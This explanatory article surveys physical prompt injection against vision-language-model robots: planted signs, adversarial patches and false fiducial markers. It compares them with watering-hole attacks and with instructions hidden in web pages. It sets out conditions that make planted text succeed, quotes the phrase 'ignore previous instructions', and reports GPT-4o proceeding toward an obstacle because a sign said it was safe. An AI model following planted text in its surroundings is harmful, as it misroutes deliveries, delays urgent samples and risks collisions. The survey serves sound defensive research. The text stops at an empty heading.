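# Planted signs and objects that mislead every robot passing a place

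## Robots that read their surroundings, and the object left in their path

A planted object is a sign, note, poster or patterned item that someone leaves in a place to change how robots that see it behave. The place might be a hospital corridor, a warehouse aisle or a pavement. The person who leaves the object never touches a robot or its software and doesn't need to know whose robots will pass. Many delivery and warehouse robots sense only geometry, such as walls, obstacles and distances. The idea depends on a newer generation, so far mostly in research, that also reads text and uses it to help choose its next move.

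A robot that reads its surroundings usually does so with a vision-language model (VLM, also called a large vision-language model or LVLM), an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes the standard design. A vision encoder converts the camera image into a sequence of numerical vectors. A language model receives those vectors alongside the words of its prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

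A robot can act on the answer only if it is in a form that a machine can carry out. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) give about the simplest example in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a table of plastic fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets from above and sent the picture to a VLM with a command, such as to place a fruit in the blue basket. The model had to return a short structured record containing the item to pick, the target basket, a list of steps and a brief reason. A conventional arm controller can work from such a record without any concept of fruit.

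Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, write the general arrangement as a function. Slightly simplified:

*A* = *f*(*s*, *u*, *v*)

Here *s* stands for the developer's standing instructions, *u* for the user's task, *v* for what the camera sees, and *A* for the resulting plan of action. Someone who plants an object changes only *v*. The attack is possible because *A* depends on *v* as well as *u*.

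### Why robots read signs at all

A robot that cannot use the directions in a building has to search for its destination. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot system called ReasonNav could find a numbered room in a large unfamiliar building within fifteen minutes. In two university buildings, it succeeded in 7 of 12 trials when it could read signs and ask people for directions, but only once when it could do neither. The gap was much smaller in a simulated hospital, where it succeeded in 8 of 14 trials with both skills and 6 of 14 without them. The researchers removed the two skills together, so the figures do not isolate the value of signs, but the incentive to build robots that read is clear enough.

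In *SignNav*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation model for the same purpose, with hospitals and airport terminals in mind. At each step, the model can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. They call public signage an implicit "instruction set" for people finding their way. They meant this as a reason to use signs, but it also means that a planted sign could misdirect a robot that follows them.

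Many working robots do not have this weakness, at least not yet. 吕 (2026), in *单台年跑2700公里、自己乘梯刷门禁 这对“医院劳模”杭州造*, a report for the newspaper Hangzhou Daily, describes two robots that carry samples around the clock in a hospital in Zhejiang, riding lifts and opening access doors by themselves. They navigate by lidar (laser ranging) and stereo depth cameras. If they use nothing else, they would register a notice taped to the wall only as part of the wall. A robot can also use signs without being vulnerable to false ones. In *Follow the Signs* (2026), a four-legged Spot robot from Boston Dynamics used signage to reach rooms in a real building, but the researchers had entered the signs on its map beforehand, so a new sign on the wall would not have affected it. A robot becomes vulnerable when it reads signs through its camera, which the same researchers plan to have it do next.

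### How a notice comes to act as an instruction

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data. A language model can't do this reliably, because the developer's instructions, the user's task and the contents of the picture all enter one context, and the model has to work out from their content what to act on. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in material an AI system reads, not in the user's request. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), a paper on attacks against robot planners, says the attack exploits the model's failure to separate data from instructions. Samarakoon and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with first formalising it, for language models that draw on outside data. When a system has a camera, that outside data includes anything with writing on it.

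Making robots ignore all writing would not work, because they would then drive past "Do Not Enter" signs. Chang and colleagues give the example of three signs that all read "turn right". One guides a vehicle around a roadblock, another belongs to a car park and is not meant for the vehicle, and the third, put up by an attacker, leads off a cliff. The camera image does not show who put up each sign. Chang and colleagues call this problem trust boundary confusion, after the line that software engineers draw between inputs a system may act on and inputs it should treat with suspicion.

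In their survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace the fault to what they call semantic authority. The robot needs to know both what a piece of text means and what that text should be allowed to change. A filter for malicious wording does not solve this, because even an innocent sentence may be one that should not override the user's task.

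A robot does not necessarily follow the text it reads. When Chang and colleagues overlaid text on images, most of the seven models they tested detected it more than 80% of the time but often left it out of their plans. GPT-5 was among the models that read the text well but disregarded it, including useful warnings. This gives a robot some protection against misleading signs, but it can also lead the robot to ignore a real one, such as a wet-paint notice.

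The same result was sharper in vision-language-action models, which turn images and commands directly into motor movements without writing out a plan. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models with visual cues such as text cards, signs and machine-readable codes. When the cue and the spoken task disagreed, no model completed the cue's task. When there was no spoken task, the models completed the cue's task 32% to 60% of the time. The researchers suspect that the zeros arose partly because the models were too poor at following cues to be hijacked by them. The main test also drew the cues onto every camera frame. When the researchers instead placed cards, signs and codes in the simulated scene as objects, completion without a spoken task fell by an average of 35 percentage points. Still, a robot waiting for its next job seems easier to mislead than one that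 already has a task.

### One delivery, from camera frame to wrong turn

A hypothetical hospital robot, modeled on ReasonNav, is carrying a tray of blood samples to a laboratory in the east wing. It has no complete map. A detector looks for doors, people and directional signs in the robot's camera images and records each one as a landmark. Separate software tracks the robot's position and the areas it has already covered.

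Someone has put up a notice in the main corridor that looks much like the hospital's own and gives false directions to the laboratory. The detector marks it as a directional sign. The robot approaches, and the VLM transcribes the words and the arrow. Software converts the arrow into a compass direction and stores "laboratory, west" with that landmark.

The VLM then chooses where to go using a list of landmarks and a drawing of the map, with no view of the corridor. The false entry in the list has the same form as an entry from a genuine sign. The VLM picks the unexplored opening at the west end, and a conventional path planner computes a clear route. The robot steers around a trolley and slows for a nurse as it carries the samples the wrong way, even though every part of it is working.

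The notice in this story gave directions, which a sign-reading robot is built to use, and contained no order addressed to a machine. A command to abandon the delivery would reach the robot the same way, but it would openly conflict with the user's task, and the experiments above suggest that the robot would often stick to the task. Obstacle avoidance doesn't help either, because the west wing is safe to drive through.

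Ordinary posters already mislead robots by accident, though the effect is milder. In their real-building trials, Chandaka and colleagues found that the detector often mistook posters for directional signs or room labels, and the robot wasted time going over to read them.

### Words, patterns and false markers

VLMs made a new kind of planted object possible, one that carries readable instructions. The robot's camera and text recognition work correctly, but the model gives the text too much weight. Samarakoon and colleagues sort such texts into plain labels that name a destination, restatements of the rule the robot should follow, notices made to look like they come from a system or safety authority, and flat contradictions of the command. People can read these texts too, but may not recognise them as planted. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025), a study of what its researchers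 call indirect environmental jailbreaks, considers text that looks just like a safety notice, an operating instruction or a sticky note, all of which are common in hospitals.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed against a model, that makes the model misread a scene without containing readable instructions. Such patches predate VLM robots. Samarakoon and colleagues trace them back to the patches of Brown and colleagues and to stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues altered so that image classifiers misread them. A patch disrupts the robot's perception, so the robot may act sensibly on a scene that is not there. Liu and colleagues therefore treat patches separately from readable signs, because patches call for more robust perception and signs call for control over what text is allowed to influence. A pattern also works mainly on the model it was computed against. Digital noise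 that Chang and colleagues computed against one VLM gave them almost complete control of it but had little effect on others.

False machine-readable markers contain no language and can mislead robots that have no VLM. Many robots rely on fiducial markers, printed codes that a camera can recognise quickly and use to work out its own position and angle. AprilTags, which look like coarse square barcodes, are a common family. *AprilTags 3D* (2020) describes typical uses, such as guiding a robotic arm to an item or a robotic boat to its dock. Someone who covers a genuine marker and puts up a false one could mislead the navigation of any robot that enters the place, according to *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021). In *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, Li (2025) considers this unlikely to matter in a closed warehouse, where the owner controls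 every tag, but a real concern in open public places. The risk in a warehouse that admits contractors and visiting drivers falls somewhere in between.

### The attack, and two it resembles

In this attack, one person plants a single object where robots go by. The attacker has no access to any robot's software, network or command channel and chooses no particular victim. Each pass, meaning one trip by one robot through the place where the object is visible, gives the attack another chance to work. This continues until someone removes the object, which may be long after the attacker has left.

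A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model drops its safety rules. Unlike a planted sign, it arrives through the channel that has the authority to set the robot's task. Liu and colleagues cite RoboPAIR, a system that automates the search for prompts that induce robots to act unsafely, and BadRobot, which showed that a model's refusals in words do not guarantee safe actions. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes attacks by point of entry. Some enter through a compromised task queue or a corrupted software call, and others through a notice on a counter, a label on an appliance or a sign on a wall. An attacker at the command interface can see a refusal, reword the request and try again. Someone who leaves a sign in a corridor gets no reply but needs no access to the interface, and the same sign stays up for the next robot.

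Holding up a sign to one vehicle is closer to planting an object that misleads every robot passing a place. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) opens with a police drone looking for a getaway car. A person on the ground holds up a sign with other instructions, and the drone gives up the search. UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the work, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, calls this environmental indirect prompt injection and stresses that it involves no software hacking. A planted object uses the same mechanism, but the person with the sign has picked a victim and a moment. In one version of the threat in *CHAI*, the attacker shows the message on a removable display and erases it afterwards to leave no evidence. In another, the attacker owns a rooftop and leaves a message there for a drone that needs to land. This is nearly a planted object, except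 that it targets one drone instead of every drone that passes.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants

The attacker has to know that robots use the place and that at least some of them read. Watching for an afternoon is enough to confirm that robots use it, but it is harder to tell from outside whether any of them read, as with the lidar-guided robots in Zhejiang.

Much else is hidden from the attacker, including the task each robot is carrying out, the angle and distance from which its camera will see the object, the model it runs, and the name its instructions give it. Published studies differ a good deal in how much of this they assume the attacker knows. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and can test texts on the model in advance, but does not know the exact image the camera will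 take. Han and colleagues withhold the prompts but let the attacker query the robot and time its responses. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot interact with the system and knows only public facts, such as the name of the model or the system.

A person who leaves an object for any passing robot is at a greater disadvantage than any of these attackers, because the robots may have different tasks and run different models. We can therefore learn less about such an object from a success rate that researchers obtained with full knowledge of the task than from one they obtained without it.

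The name a planted instruction uses can affect whether it works. In what they call a toy experiment, Ling and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude, Doubao and Gemini the name Nova and asked each to count the stoplights in an image that contained a competing instruction. The instruction worked on all four when it was addressed to "Nova", only on ChatGPT and Claude when it was addressed to nobody in particular, and on none of them when it was addressed to "Bob". This was a very small test on one question. If the pattern holds, though, it would be harder to mislead every passing robot with one sign, because wording that works on one company's fleet may fail on others.

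An attacker who doesn't know what task a passing robot is doing probably also has fewer aims to choose from. A false rule about which basket takes the fruit won't affect a robot carrying linen. To mislead every robot that passes, an object has to affect something they all do, which is mostly travelling from one place to another.

That makes delay the most natural aim. Han and colleagues looked for scene text that makes a vision-language model reason at great length before it answers. Printed on paper, such text made responses up to 4.74 times slower, without the attacker knowing the user's prompt. Even if the robot makes no other mistake, the delay can be harmful when the robot is a vehicle in traffic or is carrying blood for an urgent test.

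The invented hospital robot was diverted. To steal from it, a thief would also have to wait where it was sent and open its compartment. The possibility of theft is an inference from the diversion experiments, which ended once the robot made the wrong decision.

The risk of collision depends heavily on which decisions the robot leaves to the VLM. If the VLM only picks destinations and a separate planner steers around obstacles, a false sign can send the robot to the wrong place but cannot easily make it hit a person. The robot has less protection if the VLM itself decides whether to brake or proceed. According to UC Santa Cruz, the unsafe decisions that the *CHAI* researchers induced included crashing into another vehicle.

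Robots from several companies may also pass the same place, and on a public pavement none of those companies controls it. Browning (2026), in *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*, reports that the food-delivery platform Deliveroo is starting robot deliveries in London's Canary Wharf, with Milton Keynes, Leeds and other towns to follow. In such an arrangement, the operator (the company that runs the robots) is separate from the site owner (whoever controls the place, such as a council, a property company or a hospital trust). Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes American cities that are still exploring what data and revenue they might get from the robots on their pavements. An operator may work out that a sign misdirected its robot but have no right to remove the sign. The site owner has that right but may never hear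 that the robot went astray.

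## How the attack compares with watering-hole attacks on websites

In a watering-hole attack, the attacker compromises a website that the intended victims already visit and waits for them to come. The name refers to predators that lurk near water until their prey comes to drink. *Catching Predators at Watering Holes* (Alrwais, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) mentions attackers who got into an oil company's network through a restaurant's online menu. A company attacked this way is in much the same position as an operator whose robots are misled by a sign or object planted on somebody else's pavement. It may work out where the trouble started, but it does not run the website and cannot clean it.

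### From a familiar page to an infected computer

The attacker finds out which websites the target's staff use and picks one with weak security. After breaking in, the attacker adds a few lines of code to the site's pages without changing how they look. When somebody opens a page, the code makes the browser fetch more material from a second server. That server often belongs to another legitimate site the attacker has taken over, because a company's security tools are likely to flag a connection to a newly registered domain.

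Scripts on the second server then check what software the visitor is running. If the machine is suitable, the server sends an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to run a program without the user's consent. The program is often a remote access tool, which lets the attacker return to the machine long after the visitor has closed the page and move from there into the rest of the company's network.

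The security company RSA coined the phrase "water holing" in July 2012, when it first described a campaign it called VOHO, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The VOHO campaign*. RSA did not name the compromised sites, but Krebs on Security (2012) found several of them in server logs that Google had cached. They included Radio Free Europe, the National Democratic Institute, the Carter Center, a Massachusetts bank and a county government in Maryland. All of them silently redirected visitors to a Toronto curling website, which the attackers had also taken over.

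In *The VOHO Campaign*, RSA researcher Christopher Elisan describes the steps of the attack. The first script on the curling site checked for Windows and Internet Explorer and set a cookie, presumably to keep track of visits. The next script looked for three brands of antivirus software, and a third page checked the version of Windows and the language setting. In the first phase, the page then attacked a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched in its XML software. It installed Gh0st, a remote access tool, disguised as an update from the antivirus company Symantec.

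RSA observed the second phase from 16 to 18 July. The attackers kept the curling site and nearly all the scripts but switched to a flaw in Java, which Oracle had patched less than a month earlier. This time the malicious program posed as a Microsoft update. Neither Krebs nor Elisan reports who finally removed the redirects. RSA tried to warn about 1,000 victims, whose reactions ranged from silence to panic, and police told RSA they would have liked to be told first.

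RSA counted 32,160 computers, from 731 organisations, that the compromised sites had redirected. It saw 3,934 of them, or 12%, download the exploit files. RSA took a download as the sign of a successful attack and considered 12% a very good result for the attackers. The figure is a share of computers, not visits. The checks for Windows and Internet Explorer ran after the redirect, so the other 88% probably include many machines that the attackers could not infect.

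### How long a compromised site stays compromised

When Alrwais and colleagues began their study, only 29 watering holes were publicly known. To find more, they built a program called Eyeson that learns how much a website normally changes between visits. It looks only at the headers of the requests a browser makes while loading a page, and keeps a list of the domain names, file names, content types and other features it has seen before. For each new visit, it computes a score:

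*R* = *N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₘ

Here *N*₁ is the number of values of the first feature that are not yet on the list, and so on for all *m* features. Eyeson raises an alert if *R* falls outside the range that is likely given the site's history. An ordinary visit to one US think tank's site scored 1, while a visit in October 2014, when attackers had compromised the site, scored 39.

The researchers ran Eyeson on about 61,000 websites, mostly using copies the Internet Archive had saved over more than five years. It flagged 1.7 million of 14 million saved visits, too many to examine by hand. Blacklists, virus scanners and manual checks narrowed these to about 3,200 sites with confirmed compromises. Most website compromises are opportunistic, so identifying a watering hole requires working out what the attacker intended. The researchers sent 30 promising cases to a security company, which confirmed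 seven of the 20 it had time to analyse. They found ten more by searching for traces of known campaigns. The total of 17 therefore depends on how much checking was possible and is a poor measure of how common the attacks were.

Researchers could estimate a lifetime for 11 of the 12 campaigns behind these sites. Three lasted a single day and two about nine months. These are minimums because the archive has gaps, and they can be far too low. The archive recorded VOHO on only one day, although RSA had observed it during June and July. At the other extreme, one compromise of a website for members of the Democratic Party of Hong Kong lasted from 2012 until 2015.

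Companies tended to clean their sites quickly, and most of the long-lived cases were on the sites of campaign groups and independent news services. Volunteers or small teams run many of these sites, and the researchers found that some used server software that was two years out of date. The Chinese-language site of Reporters Without Borders remained compromised from January to June 2015, and its owners cleaned it only after the researchers reported the problem.

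In computer security, dwell time is how long an intruder goes undetected. The equivalent for a planted object is its time in place, which is how long it stays before somebody removes it. If the pattern on the web holds in buildings, time in place will depend mainly on who looks after the place. A hospital with a facilities team that approves every notice would be more like the companies, and public pavement would be more like the volunteer-run sites.

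### Two recent cases

In March 2026, Google described DarkSword, a set of exploits that combines six flaws to take over iPhones. A suspected Russian espionage group had added it to its watering-hole campaigns. According to SecurityWeek, the group's attacks on Ukraine began in December 2025 and affected only phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.6. The attacks delivered a program that stole information but left no back door.

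The other case involved no software flaw. In August 2025, Amazon reported that it had disrupted a campaign by APT29, a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to The Record's *Amazon shuts down watering hole attack attributed to Russia’s APT29 hacking group*, the group had compromised legitimate websites and diverted about 10% of their visitors to pages of its own. One of these pages imitated the checks that the web company Cloudflare uses to screen out bots. The group was trying to persuade visitors to authorise the attackers' devices on the visitors' own Microsoft accounts. A false notice in a corridor is more like this campaign than like VOHO, because the browser worked correctly and the harm came from a person following plausible instructions on a page that looked official.

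### What carries over to a corridor

Both attacks use a place where the victims go anyway, but trust matters at a different moment in each. Infosecurity Magazine says watering-hole attacks work so well partly because people visit familiar websites without taking extra precautions. A robot enters a hospital corridor because its operator sent it there, so the attacker needs no trust to bring it within range. Trust matters afterwards, because it affects how much weight the robot's vision-language model gives to a notice that looks like the hospital's own.

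Watering-hole attackers can choose their victims much more precisely than attackers who plant signs. The VOHO attackers chose sites that would draw visitors from government, finance and defence around Washington and Boston, then used scripts to reject unsuitable machines. Other attackers have filtered visitors by network address. Alrwais and colleagues monitored the site of a software company, Mannarino Systems & Software, from a university campus and saw nothing suspicious. When they moved their crawler to a supercomputing centre in San Diego, the site sent it code that gathers information about visitors. They suspect that the attackers wanted industry users rather than university ones.

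A printed sign looks the same to everyone, including security guards and researchers. The attacker still has some influence over which robots are affected, through the choice of place and through wording that matters only to some robots, such as a name or a destination. But the attacker cannot control who sees the sign, so an investigator who suspects a particular sign can read the same text the robots did.

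VOHO's 12% is not directly comparable with the success rates in robot experiments. The closest measure for a planted object is the pass success rate, the chance that one pass ends in the wrong action the attacker wanted. RSA's figure instead covers computers over a whole campaign, and its denominator includes only those that the sites had already redirected. The equivalent for robots would leave out any that drove past without reading the sign. RSA also measured an attack on real users, whereas the robot figures come from experiments whose designers knew what they were testing.

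An exploit works only on particular versions of particular programs, so we can say quite precisely which phones DarkSword could attack. Written directions do not depend on software versions, and in principle models from different companies could all follow the same sign. There is also no single update that makes a robot immune to false signs while leaving it able to use real ones. But the website attacker has many more potential targets. Millions of people carry phones with the same operating system, while a corridor might see a dozen robots from two or three companies.

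### A sign installs nothing

The two attacks differ most clearly in what happens after the visit. Elisan found that the program installed in the VOHO attack restarted whenever the user logged in and disabled the Windows feature for restoring an earlier state of the system. The attackers could send it new commands for as long as it remained on the computer. An attacker who plants a printed sign can't give the robot a second instruction or get anything back from it once it has driven out of sight. The sign may keep affecting the robot only if the robot has stored what it read, for example in its map.

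Some watering-hole attacks also install no malicious software on the victim's machine. The script on the Reporters Without Borders site ran inside the visitor's browser. It sent requests to popular Chinese websites where the visitor might already be logged in, and used a weakness in those sites to collect real names, addresses and phone numbers for the attackers. A planted object cannot send information back to the person who left it, unless the robot can be induced to send a message or bring something to where that person is waiting.

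An attacker who controls a website can also change the attack remotely. VOHO's attackers replaced one exploit with another. Alrwais and colleagues counted ten different compromises on the Hong Kong Democratic Party's sites, where the attackers seem to have kept updating their code. While Amazon was trying to stop APT29, the group moved to new infrastructure and changed how it redirected visitors, according to an Amazon statement in TechRadar's *Amazon says it stopped Russian hackers targeting Microsoft logins*. Someone who tapes up a notice that the robots ignore has to go back and put up another. An electronic display would remove this limit, and breaking into a building's own digital signs would be very much like compromising a website.

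Returning to the place is risky because the attacker has to be there in person. Elisan explains that RSA found it hard to establish who ran VOHO because attackers can work through hijacked computers, anonymity services and internet registrars that do not cooperate with investigators. These attackers can also work from another country. Someone who puts up a false sign in a hospital may pass cameras, a reception desk and staff who know which notices belong there. The risk is lower on a busy pavement, where few people pay attention to someone fixing a notice to a post.

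People can also see a planted sign, whereas visitors to the VOHO sites saw an ordinary page while their browsers fetched the malicious code in the background. A nurse in the corridor sees the same notice as the robot but may not realise that it is false. Someone who already knows the way would pay little attention to directions to a laboratory that moved last year, but might notice a sentence addressed to a robot.

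### Who can see the whole pattern

Every browser that the VOHO sites redirected contacted the curling website, so its logs recorded visitors from all the compromised sites, which allowed Krebs to identify those sites. Alrwais and colleagues used the same weakness in 2015. They noticed that attackers were sending visitors to an expired domain, bought it, and recorded requests from about 7,000 network addresses. The requests also revealed two more compromised websites. Amazon found the APT29 campaign by watching for domain names that fitted the group's habits.

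Unlike a website, a corridor has no server that every affected robot contacts. One operator may notice that two of its robots took a wrong turn and attribute this to a mapping fault, and another may notice the same thing a week later. The site owner can see the sign but not the robots' records. The attacker doesn't know how many robots the sign has misled without standing there to watch. Somebody would have to pool reports from several companies and the site owner to see the whole pattern.

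The physical version is easier to investigate once somebody suspects it. A malicious script may disappear from a page before an analyst can copy it, as happened with much of the material Alrwais and colleagues tried to check. A sign stays up until someone takes it down, and a robot that keeps its camera images will have a picture of it.

### Web pages that carry instructions for AI agents

A planted sign works more like a web page that carries instructions for the AI agents that read it than like a watering-hole attack of the VOHO kind. The sign and the page both rely on a model giving too much weight to text, whereas the watering-hole attack uses a flaw in a program.

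Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses saved in October 2025, along with two smaller sources, for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches by hand, they found about 15,400 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Many were instructions for a model to return random numbers or write a story about a tiger.

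The sites' own operators, rather than outside attackers, had placed 78% of the instructions, often to stop AI companies from copying their text or to identify automated visitors. The physical equivalent would be a hotel putting up its own "no robots" sign. Another 20% appeared in material that outsiders had posted on a platform, such as job adverts. Only 1.4% appeared in comments and other posts by users, which are the closest equivalent on the web to a notice that someone leaves in a building they do not control.

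Google searched the same public archive and found some malicious cases, but mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to keep AI agents away. The attempts showed little sophistication, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a page selling supposedly military sunglasses made 24 separate attempts to get an AI advert checker to approve it. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attempt succeeding against an advert checker in use.

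Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers first pushed their own pages up the search results so that AI agents would find them. Planting a sign or object is more like a watering-hole attack in this respect, because the attacker puts it where robots already go.

It is also hard to compare how long the two attacks last. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive and found that 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained planted instructions at that time. But site operators who wrote the instructions themselves had no reason to remove them. The lifetimes of watering-hole attacks are a better, though still rough, guide to how long an object lasts when the site owner doesn't want it there.

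### How often models obey such pages

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by giving 13 models the surrounding pages, each in four formats, and asking for a summary. The smallest models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of trials. Two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed it in 0.6% of trials and explicitly pointed it out in about a quarter. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

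These rates are far below VOHO's 12%, and they are consistent with the robot experiments in which models read text without obeying it. We can't use them as rates for robots, because the models only had to write a summary, nearly all the instructions were blunt orders to abandon the task, and the researchers tested no images.

Models obeyed the instructions on a page 3.9% of the time when they received it as plain text, but only 1.1% when they received its HTML code, which shows how a browser would display each piece of text. Site operators and others had hidden 87% of the instructions from human readers, for instance with white letters on a white background, which is visible in the code. Part of the gap arose because the longer HTML pages overwhelmed some of the smaller models, which then produced no usable answer.

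Something similar may happen in a robot that turns signs into short entries such as "laboratory, west" before its model chooses a route. The entry leaves out the typeface, the tape at the corners and the official sign two metres away that points in the other direction. Keeping the full image could help the model judge whether to trust the sign. It might help less than the code did on the web, though, because a sign that people can read contains no hidden text that would reveal the attack.

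The search also covered only 3,963 known phrases, almost all of them variations on an order to a machine. A web page with a false address or the wrong opening hours would not have matched any of them, and neither would the false directions that sent the hypothetical hospital robot to the west wing.

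## What decides whether one passing robot is misled

To mislead a passing robot, a planted sign has to come into the camera's view and appear large enough to read. The robot's model then has to make a decision while the sign is in view, and the sign has to change that decision. If any of these steps fails, the robot carries on as it should. The pass success rate, *p*, is the share of passes on which every step succeeds.

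Most experiments measure only part of this sequence. Researchers usually show a model one picture and record one answer, which gives a success rate per decision, written *q* below. A robot that drives past a sign may make several decisions or none, so *p* can be much higher or lower than *q*.

### Getting close enough to read

Ling and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of how distance, angle, blur and light affect the attack. They used a small unmanned ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a server, where a VLM chose the next command, such as stop, turn left or move forward. The vehicle drove in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road. The planted text appeared on everyday objects such as a paper bag and addressed the model by the name it was given in its instructions. Overall, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on Llama 3.2 90B, 95% on GPT-4o and 98% on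 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Attack success rates fell steeply as the text got further from the camera or turned away from it. The table shows them as percentages.

| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | Head-on | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 82 | 36 | 93 | 69 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 77 | 21 | 97 | 78 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 89 | 28 | 98 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96 | 85 | 31 | 99 | 71 | 9 |
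| Gemini 1 Flash | 92 | 76 | 17 | 95 | 82 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81 | 50 | 5 | 67 | 53 | 3 |

When the camera was up to 20 degrees off, the attack's success rate fell by no more than three points on any model, but at 60 degrees its rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% to 12%. Ling and colleagues call the attack "highly robust" to changes of viewpoint, which is fair up to 20 degrees but hard to defend at 60. In their simulations, the angle had mattered much less, and the rate against GPT-4o at 60 degrees was still 61% in a virtual city and 76% indoors.

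Light made little difference. GPT-4o followed the text 98% of the time by day and 95% at nine in the evening. Blur caused by the ground the vehicle drove over mattered more. GPT-4o followed the text 93% of the time on smooth indoor floors, 78% on brick and stone, and 30% on rough grass.

Ten volunteers also rated how legible the text in the pictures was, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o followed the text 95% of the time at night, 70% from four metres away and 12% from 60 degrees, although the volunteers gave all three a score of 3. A site manager can therefore tell rather little about whether a robot will follow a sign by judging how readable it is.

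Distance matters mainly because text farther away takes up less of the picture. In the virtual city, GPT-4o's rate was 84% when the object carrying the text filled 5% of the image and 8% when it filled 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was zero at 5%. The distance at which a robot can read text depends on the lettering, the lens, the camera's resolution and the model.

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put up printed instructions in rooms, took more than 200 photographs through Meta smart glasses, and gave them to 12 models. GPT-4o followed the instructions 26% of the time from one metre and never from 2.5 metres. At two metres the rate was 5%, far below the 91% that Ling and colleagues had measured. The newer models were not consistently safer. Between one metre and 2.5 metres, the rate fell from 67% to 29% for Qwen3-VL-235B, from 41% to 30% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 12%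 to 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Dim light and a 45-degree angle had smaller effects than distance.

The two teams used different wording and tasks, and Li and colleagues had a stricter test of success. When the task was to find an exit, for example, an attack counted only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the planted text. So the gap at two metres isn't evidence that either team measured badly, but a success rate measured at a given distance in one study shouldn't be applied to another robot.

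A robot passing a notice flat on a side wall also sees it at a sharp angle until shortly before the notice leaves the picture. Suppose a robot drives straight down a corridor, 1.5 metres from the wall, with a camera that covers 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead. When the notice is five metres ahead, the camera sees it from more than 70 degrees off head-on. The angle falls to 60 degrees when the notice is 2.6 metres ahead and to 45 degrees at 1.5 metres, where the notice leaves the picture. At one metre per second, the robot travels from the 60-degree point to the 45-degree point in about a second. A robot like ReasonNav, which drives over to signs to read them, gets a much better view.

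### What counts as being misled

Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's output contained a target word from the planted text. If the text told the model to output "stop", any answer containing "stop" counted. This test is loose when the model answers questions in full sentences, because an answer that mentions the instruction only to reject it could count as a success. The test is more convincing on the vehicle, where "stop" was one of the commands the model could issue. Even there, they do not report how often the target word appeared with no planted text in view, so some of the successes may be stops that would have happened anyway.

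Burbano and colleagues did measure that baseline in *CHAI*. They parked a second small vehicle in front of a robot vehicle, so that the right decision was to stop, and counted the attack as successful if the model decided to proceed. They placed the printed sign on or beside the parked vehicle and photographed the scene with the robot's camera, varying the parked vehicle's position and the lighting.

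With no sign, GPT-4o made the dangerous choice in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it. InternVL2.5 8B, a small open-weights model, went from 17% with no sign to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with the sign beside it. The 42% is an increase of 25 points over the baseline. For the baseline, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs instead of leaving them in place with blank paper, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the words from the effect of an extra object in the scene.

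GPT-4o's explanations show that it had noticed the danger. In one case it described the vehicle in front and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

How often a robot obeys a sign it has read varies greatly with the model and with what its designers want. In the fruit-sorting study, Samarakoon and colleagues found that GPT-4o mentioned the planted note in 35% of trials and complied in 77% of those, so the attack succeeded in 27% of all trials. Designers of navigation robots often want the robots to obey signs, as Sun and colleagues did with SignNav.

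Robots are also meant to obey warning signs. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a legged robot whose VLM marks risky parts of the scene. The researchers edited photographs of signs, removing explicit instructions such as "Do Not Walk on Path" and leaving only "DANGER" or "WARNING". Performance did not drop substantially, because the model connected the general warning with hazards it could see, such as construction barriers. The researchers present this as a strength, and it is one when the signs are genuine. This test did not cover whether the robot would also avoid a clear path because of a false "DANGER" sign with no barrier in sight.

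Nearly all the models in the vehicle tests are now old, but visual tricks can still fool newer ones. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that even the most cautious of five systems in the RoboSpoof tests was not fully resistant to them. But one of those tricks was a blurred spot on the camera, which is a different kind of attack from a planted sign.

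### A sign made for one view

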